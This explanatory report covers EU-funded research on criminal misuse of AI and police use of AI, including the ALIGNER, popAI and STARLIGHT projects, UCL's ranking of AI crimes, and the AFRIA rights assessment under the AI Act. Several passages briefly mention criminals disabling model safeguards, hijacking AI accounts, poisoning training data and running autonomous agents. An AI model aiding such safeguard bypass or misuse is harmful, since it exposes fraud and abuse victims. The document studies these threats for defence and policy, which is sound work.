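# EU-funded security research on criminal misuse of AI and AI in policing

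## How the EU commissions research on AI, crime and policing

The European Union funds research on how criminals may misuse artificial intelligence (AI) and how the police may use it lawfully. EU documents call the users of this research "law enforcement agencies" (LEAs), meaning police forces and other public bodies that prevent, investigate or detect crime. The main competition for funding opened in 2020, and three projects won grants. ALIGNER drew up a roadmap of what the police need from AI and what criminals may do with it. popAI studied the ethical and social issues. STARLIGHT, by far the largest, built AI tools for police forces. All three projects have ended. A newer competition, on the criminal misuse of emerging technologies, had a deadline in November 2026.

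### From work programme to grant

The EU funds this research through its seven-year framework programmes. Horizon 2020 ran from 2014 to 2020. Its successor, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and has a budget of €93.5 billion, according to Innovation News Network's *EU unveils €14bn Horizon Europe work programme*. Cluster 3 ("Civil Security for Society") is the part of Horizon Europe dedicated to security research, and it funds only civilian applications.

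The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes call topics in a work programme. Each topic describes a problem, the results the Commission wants, the budget and the conditions for taking part. Consortia of universities, companies, police forces and other bodies then submit competing proposals. Independent experts evaluate the proposals, and the winners sign a grant agreement and begin work. The Commission therefore sets the research questions, and consortia propose methods for answering them. A project can seldom change its question.

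Each topic also specifies a type of grant. A coordination and support action funds networking, studies and recommendations, but not technology development. An innovation action funds the development and testing of technology that is close to use. A research and innovation action funds earlier work, such as producing new knowledge or a first working version of a tool. When the Commission wants technology, it usually sets a target on the scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs), which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation).

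This process takes years. According to *Developing a research roadmap regarding Artificial Intelligence in support of Law Enforcement*, from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, the 2020 competition opened on 12 March 2020 and closed on 27 August. The Commission may take up to five months to announce the outcome and three more to sign the grants. The three winning projects started on 1 October 2021, thirteen months after the deadline, and the last of them finished in January 2026. The Commission's call listed image recognition, machine translation and music generation as examples of everyday AI, and ChatGPT did not appear until fourteen months into the projects.

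Competition for funding is stiff. The European Research Executive Agency's *Better Protect the EU and its Citizens against Crime and Terrorism* lists 247 proposals for six Cluster 3 crime and terrorism topics in 2023, 126 for eight topics in 2024 and 153 for four topics in 2025, with between €36 million and €43.5 million available each year. Applicants also need to know how to read a work programme. The Munich police, who later became a partner in ALIGNER, took advice from BayFOR, a Bavarian agency that helps applicants for EU funds. In BayFOR's *EU project ALIGNER*, an officer credits the agency with pointing out "hidden" requirements for the topic elsewhere in the work programme.

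### The 2020 call

The European Commission promised "a balanced assessment of opportunities and challenges" for law enforcement in the title of the call, H2020-SU-AI-2020. In its *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020*, the Commission argued that smaller countries may fall behind because AI demands heavy technical and financial investment, and that pooling the effort would bring economies of scale, common standards and access to the large datasets that no single force has. In the longer run, it hoped for a European AI hub for law enforcement, where police could test new tools under realistic legal and organisational constraints.

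It then set out four questions: how AI can help the police prevent, detect and investigate crime and monitor borders; how to prevent malicious use of AI, including misuse of tools the police themselves commission; how to protect police AI against attack; and how AI can protect police computer systems. The work was divided into three topics.

| Topic | Grant type | Indicative budget | Proposals | Winner |
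|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU-AI01: research roadmap | Coordination and support action | €1.5 million | 5 | ALIGNER |
| SU-AI02: tools, and protection against attacks on AI | Innovation action | €17 million | 5 | STARLIGHT |
| SU-AI03: human, ethical, social, legal and organisational aspects | Coordination and support action | €1.5 million | 13 | popAI |

The Commission wanted the roadmap to cover the areas where AI would benefit the police, the areas where it could threaten security, the cybersecurity requirements for AI used by police, and ways to prevent or limit criminal use. Applicants had to promise recommendations backed by evidence and real-life police scenarios, and to update them at least every six months. The recommendations also had to cover future work under Horizon Europe and other EU funds, so the winning applicant would be advising on later funding competitions.

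The tools topic was much broader. *Secure and resilient Artificial Intelligence technologies, tools and solutions*, on the Commission's public research database CORDIS, gives its full text. Applicants had to build a platform of compatible AI tools that the police could access directly by the end of the project. They had to bring the technology to TRL 7 or 8, roughly from a prototype working in the field to a finished and qualified system. They also had to protect police AI against manipulation and attack. Much of the text concerns data. Police data are sensitive, and a dataset that is lawful in one country may not be usable in another. The Commission therefore asked applicants to compare national laws and identify the changes in legislation that would let researchers build European training datasets.

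For the third topic, the Commission sought an "exhaustive analysis" of the human, social and organisational aspects of police AI, covering the concerns of both citizens and officers. Ideal-ist's *Human factors, and ethical, societal, legal and organisational aspects* reproduces the text, which includes officers' worries about dependence on machines and the effect of AI on their jobs and decisions. This small topic drew 13 of the 23 proposals, while the other two drew five each. One proposal won in each topic.

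### The three projects

ALIGNER ran from October 2021 to September 2024 on €1.5 million. Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, coordinated it. The other six partners were the Basque, Swedish and Munich police, the company CBRNE Ltd, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the university KU Leuven. The project set up two advisory boards, one of police practitioners and one of researchers, industry professionals, ethicists and civil society representatives. Together, the boards brought in more than 60 experts, who contributed to eight workshops, according to CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement*.

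popAI was the shortest of the three. It lasted 24 months, from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2023, by the dates in TU Eindhoven's *Law enforcement and privacy*, and had its coordinator in Agia Paraskevi, near Athens. It brought together security practitioners, AI scientists, ethics and privacy researchers, and civil society organisations. In its final summary, CORDIS's *A European Positive Sum Approach towards AI tools*, the project describes itself as the first EU security research action dedicated to the ethical, social and organisational aspects of police AI. It also set up five trial "hubs", in Greece, Germany, Slovakia, Italy and Spain, as a model for the European hub that the Commission had in mind.

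STARLIGHT was much larger. CEA's *Launch of EU-funded project STARLIGHT* (2021) put its budget at €18.8 million, of which the EU paid €17.0 million. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, coordinated the project and at the start counted 52 partners from 18 countries, including 15 law enforcement agencies. The Estonian Research Council's *Sustainable Autonomy and Resilience for LEAs using AI against High priority Threats* gives 54, while a page of the same title by VTT, a Finnish partner, gives 53. The project record, CORDIS's *Law enforcement to fight AI-related crime with AI solutions*, probably explains most of the difference. It lists 54 organisations, made up of a coordinator and 53 participants, and shows that two participants left before the end, leaving 52.

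STARLIGHT also seems to have had a four-month extension. It was planned to last 48 months and end on 30 September 2025, and the Estonian entry still has that date. But VTT gives 31 January 2026, as does the project page of Vicomtech, another partner. The project produced or improved more than 70 AI tools, according to CORDIS's *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*. One collects and classifies illicit content from the dark web, and another scans computer logs for traces of hidden activity. The article gives no figure for how many forces use the tools in daily work.

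### The 2026 topic on emerging technologies

Horizon Europe has no direct successor to the three-part call of 2020. The closest topic in the current round is HORIZON-CL3-2026-01-FCT-02, on "preventing and countering the misuse of emerging technologies for criminal purposes". The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027, Civil Security for Society* (2025) lists generative AI among these technologies, alongside quantum technologies, new biometrics, cloud computing and new means of communication. It budgets €9 million for the topic, enough for two projects of about €4.5 million each. Every consortium must include at least two police authorities from different countries as full partners. Police academies, forensic institutes, and border and customs services do not count as police authorities.

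The grant is a research and innovation action with a target of TRL 5, meaning technology that works in a relevant test environment. The Commission required technology two or three levels higher in 2020, so even a successful project will produce tools that need more development before police officers can rely on them. Getting research into use is a known weakness of the whole field. The Commission calls uptake "a constant challenge", and for the crime topics it favours proposals that give the police partners access to the results at little or no cost.

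Applicants must give balanced attention to two tasks. One is to develop tools, methods and training that help police deal with criminal misuse of the chosen technology. The other is to address lawful access to data, meaning how police with legal authority obtain information from, say, a phone or a cloud service. Lawful access is contentious because encryption that protects everyone also shuts out investigators, and a means of access created for the police may be used by others too. Elsewhere in the work programme, the Commission undertakes to uphold police access to digital evidence "without compromising or weakening privacy safeguards or cybersecurity". It leaves applicants to work out how to do both, and expects the results to include clear guidelines for balancing security needs against privacy.

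The Commission also invites proposals on technologies that other Horizon Europe crime projects do not already cover. One of those projects, VIGILANT, spent three years developing tools against online disinformation and related crime and was closing in late 2025, according to ADAPT Centre's *The Vigilant Project Holds Final General Assembly in Freiburg* (2025). A new consortium could still propose work on AI-generated disinformation, but its case would be stronger if it showed how it would build on VIGILANT's work.

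The role of Europol, the EU's police agency, has changed since 2020. It was a partner in STARLIGHT, but under the current rules it may not help prepare proposals, and applicants may not contact it before the award. Winners whose work falls within its mandate should then involve its Innovation Lab, including in validating the results. Proposals were due by 5 November 2026, and the European Research Executive Agency plans to inform applicants of the outcome in April 2027.

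### Do the calls take the benefits for granted?

One objection to the 2020 call is that the Commission assumed AI is good for policing and spent most of the money on producing more of it.

The call's wording tends to favour police use of AI. In the roadmap topic, the Commission listed three kinds of potential benefit, the first being "proactive policing", which means anticipating crime rather than reacting to it. (The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation, has since banned one version of this, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime.) The four questions in the call's introduction concern helping the police, stopping criminals and securing systems, and none is about which uses the police should give up. Even in the ethics topic, applicants had to suggest approaches that "stimulate the acceptance of AI tools", and one expected result was greater public awareness of the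 benefits. The popAI project adopted this aim. Its project description, CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence in law enforcement*, gives its "core vision" as fostering trust in AI for security. A project with that aim can criticise particular tools, but it would be awkward for it to conclude that citizens are right to withhold their trust.

In the ethics topic, the Commission asked about acceptance, but it also wanted to know what the law forbids and when, and it put the societal dimension "at the core" of the work. Applicants for the €17 million, as well as those for the smaller grants, had to address such concerns. They had to analyse the effects of AI on democracy and design tools that were free of racial and gender bias and whose decisions people could follow.

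The second half of the objection, about money, is weaker than it first looks. Tools took €17 million of €20 million, or 85%, but that share only partly reflects the Commission's priorities. Software that has to work in the field costs more than workshops and reports, and STARLIGHT had over fifty organisations to pay. Divided equally, its EU grant comes to a little over €300,000 per partner, compared with about €214,000 in ALIGNER.

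Civil society partners ought to be the better safeguard, since they could object from inside a project. In all three topics, the Commission expected the consortium to include civil society organisations, but this seems to have had limited effect. None of ALIGNER's seven partners is a civil society organisation, and civil society took part through an advisory board. VTT's list for STARLIGHT consists of police forces, ministries, research bodies, universities and companies, with no recognisable civil liberties group. Only popAI lists civil society organisations among those it brought together. All three projects also started on the same day, so STARLIGHT planned its tools before popAI or ALIGNER had any findings, although both could still influence the later stages.

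The 2026 topic offers less on this point than the 2020 call did. The Commission says that ethics and fundamental rights "must be at the heart of security research", that citizens should help to assess the social impact of security technologies, and that solutions should intrude as little as possible. The topic's first expected result includes full respect for fundamental rights, but its entry conditions are weaker. *Better protect the EU and its citizens against crime and terrorism* (Milisavljevic, 2026), a Commission briefing for applicants, sets out that year's six crime topics. Those on missing persons, addiction and attacks in places such as schools each require at least two civil society or non-governmental organisations, while the topic on emerging technologies and access to data requires none, even though it conflicts most plainly with privacy.

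The eleven crime and terrorism topics for 2026 and 2027 again include no companion ethics project. None is a coordination and support action, the type of grant that paid for ALIGNER and popAI. The winning consortia can include lawyers, ethicists and rights groups, but those members will be examining their own consortium's tools.

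## Assessing how criminals could use AI or attack police AI

The 2020 call was for research on how to prevent malicious use of AI. ALIGNER first had to work out what that use might look like, and it used expert workshops because there were no reliable crime statistics. STARLIGHT worked on the narrower problem of how police can protect their own AI systems from attack.

### Tool, target and police target

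Criminals can use AI, for example to clone a voice and pose as a relative in trouble, or attack it, for example by corrupting the data from which a company's model learns. Attacks on police AI use much the same techniques but do different damage. If an offender can fool a program that searches seized computers for illegal images, other crimes go undetected, and a court may start to doubt evidence the program has already produced.

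Real incidents do not always fit one category. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Janus, 2026) describes LameHug, a data-stealing program that uses Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write its commands. Nobody has broken into Qwen, so AI is only a tool here. Janus also describes hijacked accounts on commercial AI services, which give criminals anonymous access to models with their safety limits bypassed. Such an account is first a target and then a tool. An investigator needs the first label to trace the account's owner and the second to trace the people later deceived. If the stolen account belonged to a police force, all three categories would apply.

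Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, a paper for the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI, divides the field differently, into crimes against, using, in and by the machine. In crimes "in" the machine, the content itself is illegal, such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Crimes "by" the machine are offences that an autonomous system commits. They are the hardest to place in the threefold division, since there may be no criminal using the AI as a tool. Maras expects them in future and warns that courts will struggle to decide who is liable.

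### ALIGNER's scenarios and taxonomy

ALIGNER's two advisory boards supplied most of the project's outside knowledge, and their members also linked it to more than 30 other research projects on AI and policing. ALIGNER's final report on CORDIS lists eight workshops, while CORDIS's *A roadmap for AI technology in law enforcement* describes four, one for each main topic. In both accounts, the workshops covered criminal use of AI, police needs, law and ethics, and policy recommendations.

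The project began with a general "world scenario" and then chose topics for more specific ones. Four concerned crime:

- disinformation and social manipulation
- cybercrime against individuals
- cybercrime against organisations
- AI-enabled cars, robots and drones

For each scenario, ALIGNER identified relevant AI technologies, assessed their risks and summarised the results on "scenario cards". Each card described one technology, including how actively people were developing it, its technology readiness level and its risks. The experts then used the scenarios and cards to discuss what the police would need, what the law allowed and where more research was necessary.

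The cards seem better suited to choosing police technology than to predicting crime. The project presents its assessments as help for forces deciding what to buy, and it scored technologies for police use by a separate method. A high readiness level means that a tool is nearly fit for police service, but it is a poor guide to when criminals will start using the same technology, because criminals can tolerate tools that often fail. A phishing campaign, which sends fake messages to obtain passwords or money, can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it. Criminals can also skip development. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), fraudsters frequently rely on public language models whose safeguards they have disabled.

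ALIGNER also produced a taxonomy, or classification, of AI-supported crime, which its CORDIS project description said would be used to find ways to prevent criminal use of AI. That may be too much to expect of a classification, but it could help countries collect comparable figures on AI crime. Maras argues that they first need common definitions and categories, and a taxonomy tested with police officers would be a sensible starting point, but only if forces adopted it when recording offences. The final report mentions police forces and other research projects using ALIGNER's results to check AI systems against the AI Act, but it does not mention any force recording crimes under the taxonomy.

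The project calls the taxonomy "empirically validated against the needs of end users", meaning that it checked the categories with the people who would use them. This does not establish that the categories match the crimes that actually occur, which would take a large set of recorded cases. *The Misuse of AI Technologies in Criminal Activities* (Svahn, Casaburo and Jarlsbo, 2025) is a later academic version, but the copy in the University of Luxembourg's open repository is under embargo until January 2028. ALIGNER's summaries do not list the categories, which makes the taxonomy harder for outsiders to judge or reuse.

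### An earlier ranking by University College London

University College London (UCL) had already used expert workshops to assess AI crime, and it also ranked the threats, which ALIGNER's summaries do not. In February 2019 it brought together 31 people for two days: 14 academics, 10 people from the public sector, including police and defence, and 7 from private companies. Most worked in Britain. The organisers had gathered examples beforehand from research, news and fiction, and they published the results in 2020.

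The delegates worked in groups of four to six and rated each crime on four measures: how much harm it would do, how much the criminal would profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. "Profit" included achieving any criminal aim, such as spreading terror. The groups wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a grid for each measure, with seven columns and most of the spaces in the middle. This technique, called Q-sorting, makes people pick out the extreme cases without spending time on fine distinctions between average ones.

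The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four measures on a common scale. They then calculated an overall score:

*severity = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)*

The first sum represents a crime's chance of success and the second its impact. A crime with 2 on the first and −1 on the second scores −1, so an easy but fairly harmless crime cannot rank high. The organisers counted 18 crimes in the final ranking but describe 20.

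| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation (ranked first), driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots, fraudulent "AI" products, data poisoning, learning-based cyberattacks, attack drones, denial of access to online services, tricking face recognition, market manipulation |
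| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forged art and music |

A workshop like this is a good way to widen the list of threats, because detectives who know how fraud gangs make money and engineers who know what a model can do are each unlikely to think of every combination alone. Ranking the threats also makes participants explain their priorities.

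The scores are relative because the grid forces some crimes to the top even if all of them are rare. A high rank therefore does not measure how often a crime will happen. The weights are also a choice, and the organisers were unsure how to combine the four measures. With only six groups, they could not analyse disagreement in any detail.

The 31 participants formed their opinions in the same building, so those opinions are not independent evidence. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release. The organisers cited the story to support the high achievability score for AI-written fake news. They accepted that current events had shaped the discussions and that some of the concerns might prove temporary. ALIGNER had an advantage here because it met its experts repeatedly over three years. It planned its first roadmap for September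 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The last update, Lückerath, Wischott and colleagues' *ALIGNER D5.8 Final Update of the Research Roadmap for AI* (2024), came out after nearly two years of widespread chatbot use.

### How the scenarios have held up

Europol has since published two assessments that can be used to check the scenarios. Its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) covers organised crime as a whole. It appears every four years, as Riehle (2025) notes in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, so there is no 2026 edition. The closest to a successor is Europol's 2026 cybercrime assessment, which draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that the agency supported in 2025. Most of that intelligence is qualitative, so it can show that a crime is happening but not how common it is.

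Both cybercrime scenarios have occurred. Criminals use generative AI to write convincing messages in many languages, imitate bank staff and police officers, and draft scripts for call-centre fraudsters. Europol also reports that voice chatbots now screen large numbers of potential victims before a human fraudster takes over. Janus cites a French woman who paid more than a million dollars to scammers posing as a famous actor. An employee at a Hong Kong company paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfake versions of colleagues. Staff at the advertising group WPP recognised a similar attempt and paid nothing. These cases support UCL's decision to rank impersonation first.

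The effect of disinformation is harder to judge. Fabricated images and audio clips circulated during the 2024 US presidential election, so the content that ALIGNER and UCL anticipated exists. Janus, who works for an AI security company, writes that AI has shifted public opinion "at adversaries' will", but gives only examples of false content and no measurement of its effect on voters. UCL's delegates had also considered the effects of fake news uncertain.

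The scenario on cars, robots and drones has the least evidence. Europol's 2025 assessment lists drones among the tools that criminals already use, but does not describe them as AI-controlled, and it places "unmanned systems" among future developments. Criminals were already flying ordinary remote-controlled drones into prisons before the UCL workshop. The 2026 assessment covers only cybercrime, so the absence of vehicles from it is not evidence either way. UCL's high ranking for driverless vehicles as weapons looks premature, though its delegates were considering the next 15 years, up to 2034.

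AI-generated child sexual abuse material may be the most serious omission. It is not on UCL's list or among ALIGNER's four scenario topics, although it could come under cybercrime against individuals. Europol now treats this material as a growing problem that makes real victims harder to identify. In Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led investigation into a subscription service for such material, police in 19 countries identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Even if the crime had been on UCL's list, the delegates would probably have marked it down. They tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many, which is why stalking came near the bottom.

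None of ALIGNER's four topics is about AI agents either. These systems plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, and they too could fit under cybercrime. UCL came closer by considering learning-based cyberattacks, which would probe many systems at once and tailor an attack to each. The delegates thought such attacks harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could carry them out.

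Europol's position on AI agents is not entirely clear. The fraud chapter of its 2026 assessment calls their use "a developing driver for crime". Later in the assessment, Europol writes that cybercriminals have "already begun" to use agents that can run entire criminal operations with little or no human involvement, but it describes no such case. The safest reading is that criminals are experimenting with agents and that their progress is unknown.

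The same uncertainty applies to AI crime in general. Maras says "we don't really know" how widespread it is. Almost all the information comes from court cases, government press releases and news reports, and no country has a standard system to draw on. Even individual cases can be doubtful, because a telephone fraud victim's report of hearing a relative's voice does not alone establish that the caller used AI. In *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), the British research centre CETaS judged that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially.

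Reports of financial sexual extortion of children to the main US reporting centre rose from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. This crime resembles the large-scale blackmail that UCL ranked high, but Europol does not say how much of the increase is due to AI. Extortionists can also commit it without AI, using real images and ordinary messaging apps.

### Protecting police AI

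STARLIGHT mainly built tools, and work on protecting them seems to have started slowly. Its CORDIS report for October 2022 to March 2024 calls understanding AI vulnerabilities "paramount" but describes only "preliminary work": a study of ways to gather intelligence on threats, and a basic method for organisations to assess their own risk of cyberattack. By then STARLIGHT was 30 months into a planned 48. It had already produced 18 new data tools and 23 new datasets, and launched 19 development cycles, each led by a police force and a technical partner. Testing for weaknesses within those cycles from the start would have been safer, because a fault in the training data is hard to remove once several tools depend on it.

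The project's CORDIS publication list includes later papers on related problems. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (2024), by Gallego and colleagues, deals with systems that sort data into categories. A 2026 paper by Camacho and colleagues presents a framework for analysing the cybersecurity risks of systems with AI components. Other papers deal with corrupted data and with intrusion detectors that resist manipulation. Most of these methods are general and would be as useful to a bank as to a police force. A force would still have to test them on its own systems and data, and against the offenders it expects to face.

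One paper, *Explainability versus Security* (2025), by Pawlicki and colleagues, is about a conflict between two aims of the 2020 call, making police tools understandable and protecting them against manipulation. An explanation of why a tool flagged a file helps an officer or a defence lawyer challenge a mistake, but it may also show an offender what to change next time. A police force can limit that risk by controlling who sees the detailed explanation, though a defendant may need that detail to contest the evidence.

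It is unclear how urgent the threat is. Maras reports that criminals have corrupted training data and manipulated the inputs of AI systems, but neither that paper nor Europol's 2026 assessment describes an attack on AI used by the police. Such attacks may be rare, or forces may fail to notice them or prefer not to publicise them. UCL's delegates put evading AI detection in the lowest group, partly because they doubted it was achievable and partly because they saw little direct harm or profit in it. The second reason understates the threat to the police, because the harm from defeating a detection system lies in the crimes it then misses, and the delegates scored those crimes separately or not at all.

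## Assessing an AI system before the police use it

ALIGNER designed a three-stage method for police forces considering an AI technology. A force first judges whether the technology is worth having, then looks for risks, and finally examines the effects on people's rights. A technology moves to the next stage only if it gets a "significant" score. The project planned to put around 20 technologies from its scenarios through all three stages.

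### The technology impact assessment

ALIGNER adapted the first stage from a method for judging immature technologies that was presented at a NATO conference in 2019. Police participants score a technology from 1 to 4 on fourteen criteria. Six concern added value, meaning how much the technology would improve the force's work, and eight concern feasibility, meaning how likely it is to work as advertised.

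- **Added value:** need, comparative effectiveness, beneficial side effects, flexibility, future-proofness, and additional potential in future
- **Feasibility:** blocking factors, comparative costs, reliability of the cost estimate, type of investment, technical feasibility, usability, credibility, and incentives to acquire or develop the technology

At an ALIGNER workshop, participants voted by holding up one to four fingers. If the highest and lowest scores differed by more than one step, the people who gave them explained why, and everyone voted again. The group then took the average. If a large difference remained, the organisers encouraged participants to write down the strongest argument on each side.

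Suppose five officers are rating the need for a tool that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, using invented scores. They vote 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The highest and lowest votes are two steps apart, so an officer who voted 4 argues that the tool would help the force decide which violent partners to watch. The officer who voted 2 replies that a paper checklist already does this. They vote again, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, for an average of 3.2. After voting on the other criteria, the officers might arrive at 3.1 for added value and 2.6 for feasibility. ALIGNER's table converts each such pair into a priority from L1 to L6, where a higher number means a stronger case for research or investment.

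The second vote is useful because it brings out objections that an average would hide. Averaging the scores is less convincing, because ALIGNER describes its scales as ordinal and non-linear. The step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, but an average treats all steps as equal. An average can also hide a fatal problem. A tool that scores 1 on blocking factors and 4 on the other seven feasibility criteria averages 3.6, even if the blocking factor makes it unusable. ALIGNER lets each force decide how to combine the scores, so a force could sensibly treat a 1 on certain criteria as a veto.

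### The risk assessment

ALIGNER's public accounts give much less detail on the second stage. The project's 2025 book chapter on the method describes it as unfinished. The plan was to review the known risks of AI, then the existing instruments for assessing them and the technical and organisational measures for reducing them. CORDIS lists a later deliverable, *Risk Assessment of AI technologies for EU LEAs*, which covers the method and the results of applying it, but the entry does not describe the scoring.

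A police force should not use its own risk score from the second stage to decide whether to carry out the third, the rights assessment. Under the AI Act, the duty to assess rights depends on the system's legal category, so a force that skipped the assessment because of a low score could break the law.

### How AFRIA works

The third stage is the ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (AFRIA). Casaburo of KU Leuven and Irina Marsh of CBRNE Ltd explain it in *Ensuring fundamental rights compliance and trustworthiness of law enforcement AI systems* (2024).

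The police force itself fills in AFRIA before it first uses the system, with a team that has legal, technical and operational expertise. It updates the answers whenever the system or its use changes significantly. Each AFRIA covers one system used for one purpose or a few connected purposes. The team starts by recording what will trigger the system's use, when, where and how often it will run, and which people it will affect. These details matter because the same face recognition program poses different risks when police use it to search for a missing child than when they use it at a political demonstration.

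The first of AFRIA's two templates deals with four groups of rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- the presumption of innocence, an effective remedy and a fair trial
- equality and non-discrimination
- freedom of expression and information
- private life and the protection of personal data

Each group has three columns. The "challenge" column lists features of an AI system that could harm the right. In the "evaluation" column, the team writes whether and how each challenge applies, and must give reasons if it decides one does not. Where possible, the challenges have negative wording ("There is no…") because people filling in forms tend to agree with the statements, and agreeing with these means admitting a problem.

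The third column is for the estimated risk level, which the team works out from the impact of the harm and its likelihood.

| Level | Impact on the people affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insignificant: no consequences | Rare: only in exceptional circumstances |
| 2 | Minor: little consequence | Unlikely: may occur at some time, but probably will not |
| 3 | Moderate: some harm | Possible: may occur at some time, and probably will |
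| 4 | Major: significant harm | Likely: will probably occur in many or most circumstances |
| 5 | Extreme: significantly detrimental harm | Almost certain: will occur in many or most circumstances |

The team finds where the two levels meet on a five-by-five matrix, which gives an overall risk of low, limited, serious or critical.

The second template, on governance, is for reducing those risks. Its seven sections follow the requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group set out in 2019: human control, technical reliability and security, privacy and sound handling of data, transparency about how the system works, fair treatment of different groups, benefit to society and the environment, and clear responsibility for the results. Each section lists minimum standards. If a standard could reduce a risk from the first template, the form automatically shows that risk and its rating next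 to the standard. The team describes what it has done or will do to meet the standard, rates the risk again on the same matrix, names a responsible department, and sets a timetable.

### A tool that predicts offending

Casaburo and Marsh illustrate the templates with a tool that predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime. They warn that people the tool labels as potential criminals may be investigated without reasonable suspicion and may then have to prove the tool wrong, which undermines the presumption of innocence. The entries below, including the ratings, are invented to show how one challenge is entered in both templates.

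| Part of AFRIA | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Challenge | There is no explanation of the score that a suspect could use to contest it. |
| Evaluation | Applies. Officers see a number from 1 to 100 and no reasons. |
| Initial risk | Major impact, likely: serious |
| Mitigation, under "transparency" | The supplier adds the main factors behind each score. The force stores them and gives them to the defence. |
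| Final risk | Major impact, unlikely: limited |
| Responsibility | Legal department, before first use |

The rating is lower here only because an explanation makes a wrong score less likely to go unchallenged. The tool will still be wrong just as often. Explanations may also do little for equality. Casaburo and Marsh point out that historical crime data are partly a record of police activity, so an explanation could correctly list factors that are themselves the product of biased policing.

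The team should be equally careful about human review, another common mitigation. The paper cites research finding that people overrule an AI system mainly when its output does not fit their stereotypes. A force that lowers a rating because "an officer checks every score" therefore needs evidence of how its officers use the scores.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement. It treats discrimination as "a core feature of risk profiling" and judges both technical measures and human review insufficient. If that is right, no measure a force enters in the mitigation column will do much to improve the equality rating. AFRIA allows for this, since the team can leave a risk at "critical", but Casaburo and Marsh set no level at which a force must give up the system.

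### The ban in Article 5

Before scoring anything, the force should have checked whether Article 5 of the AI Act bans the system. The article bans systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

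If the tool in the example calculates its score only from details such as a person's age, address and employment history, it is illegal. Explanations and human checks cannot make it lawful, and the "limited" rating in the table is irrelevant. If the tool also uses objective facts about a crime, such as a threat that a witness reported, the ban may not apply. The tool would still be "high-risk", the Act's category for permitted uses subject to strict duties, because it profiles people for law enforcement.

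The word "solely" limits the ban, so a supplier could add one minor fact about an offence to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. A force should ask for a full list of the tool's inputs and test how much the scores change without the personal profile, and then with only the profile. If the other facts barely affect the scores, the force would struggle to argue that the tool does not rely solely on profiling.

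DIGIDEFENCE (2026), a self-assessment form for AI in security, puts the questions in a better order. Its opening section lists the Act's banned practices, including this type of crime prediction, and users must say whether any of them applies to their system before they reach the questions on risk. A force using ALIGNER's method could make the same check before its first vote.

### Article 27 and the new timetable

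Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe:

1. how they will use the system
2. for how long and how often
3. which people and groups it is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what they will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

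AFRIA's opening table covers the first three points, its rights template the fourth, and its governance template the last two. The sixth deserves extra attention because most mitigation aims to prevent harm, but a police force also needs a plan for people the system has already harmed.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement, according to the law firm COBALT. Separate rules cover systems already on the market.

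The delay happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. European Parliament Research counts only one standard, on quality management, published by October 2026. The 2025 ban on crime prediction stays in force, so a police force buying a prediction tool today must already obey Article 5. It has about a year before Article 27 applies, but data protection law may require a separate impact assessment in the meantime.

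There still seems to be no official EU template. The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce it, to write one. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a blog post by the compliance company Regulia, reported in spring 2026 that the Office had not published the template, and no later announcement has been found. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, has asked for meaningful public consultation on it.

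In the meantime, public bodies can use unofficial guides. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases and is mainly for public authorities. A police force that fills in AFRIA now may have to move its answers to the official form later, but most of the work should carry over because both cover the same six legal points.

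### Strengths and weaknesses of AFRIA

Casaburo and Marsh's main argument for AFRIA is that it starts from law. Ethical principles have no agreed vocabulary, they write, whereas the Charter's rights are binding and come with established tests for deciding when the state may limit them. They also describe AFRIA as the only instrument that dealt specifically with police AI and was ready for forces to use. Police officers, developers, lawyers, researchers and civil society representatives commented on its method, completeness and usability at workshops and conferences. Their comments help show whether people can follow the form, but not whether two teams would give the same system the same rating or whether the ratings match the harm that later occurs.

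Two teams could easily disagree, because some of the levels overlap. "Likely" and "almost certain" both refer to "many or most circumstances", and only the word "probably" separates them. "Significant" and "significantly detrimental" harm are almost as hard to tell apart. A force could reduce the problem by defining the levels itself before it starts, for example by deciding that "likely" means one to five wrongful stops per hundred uses.

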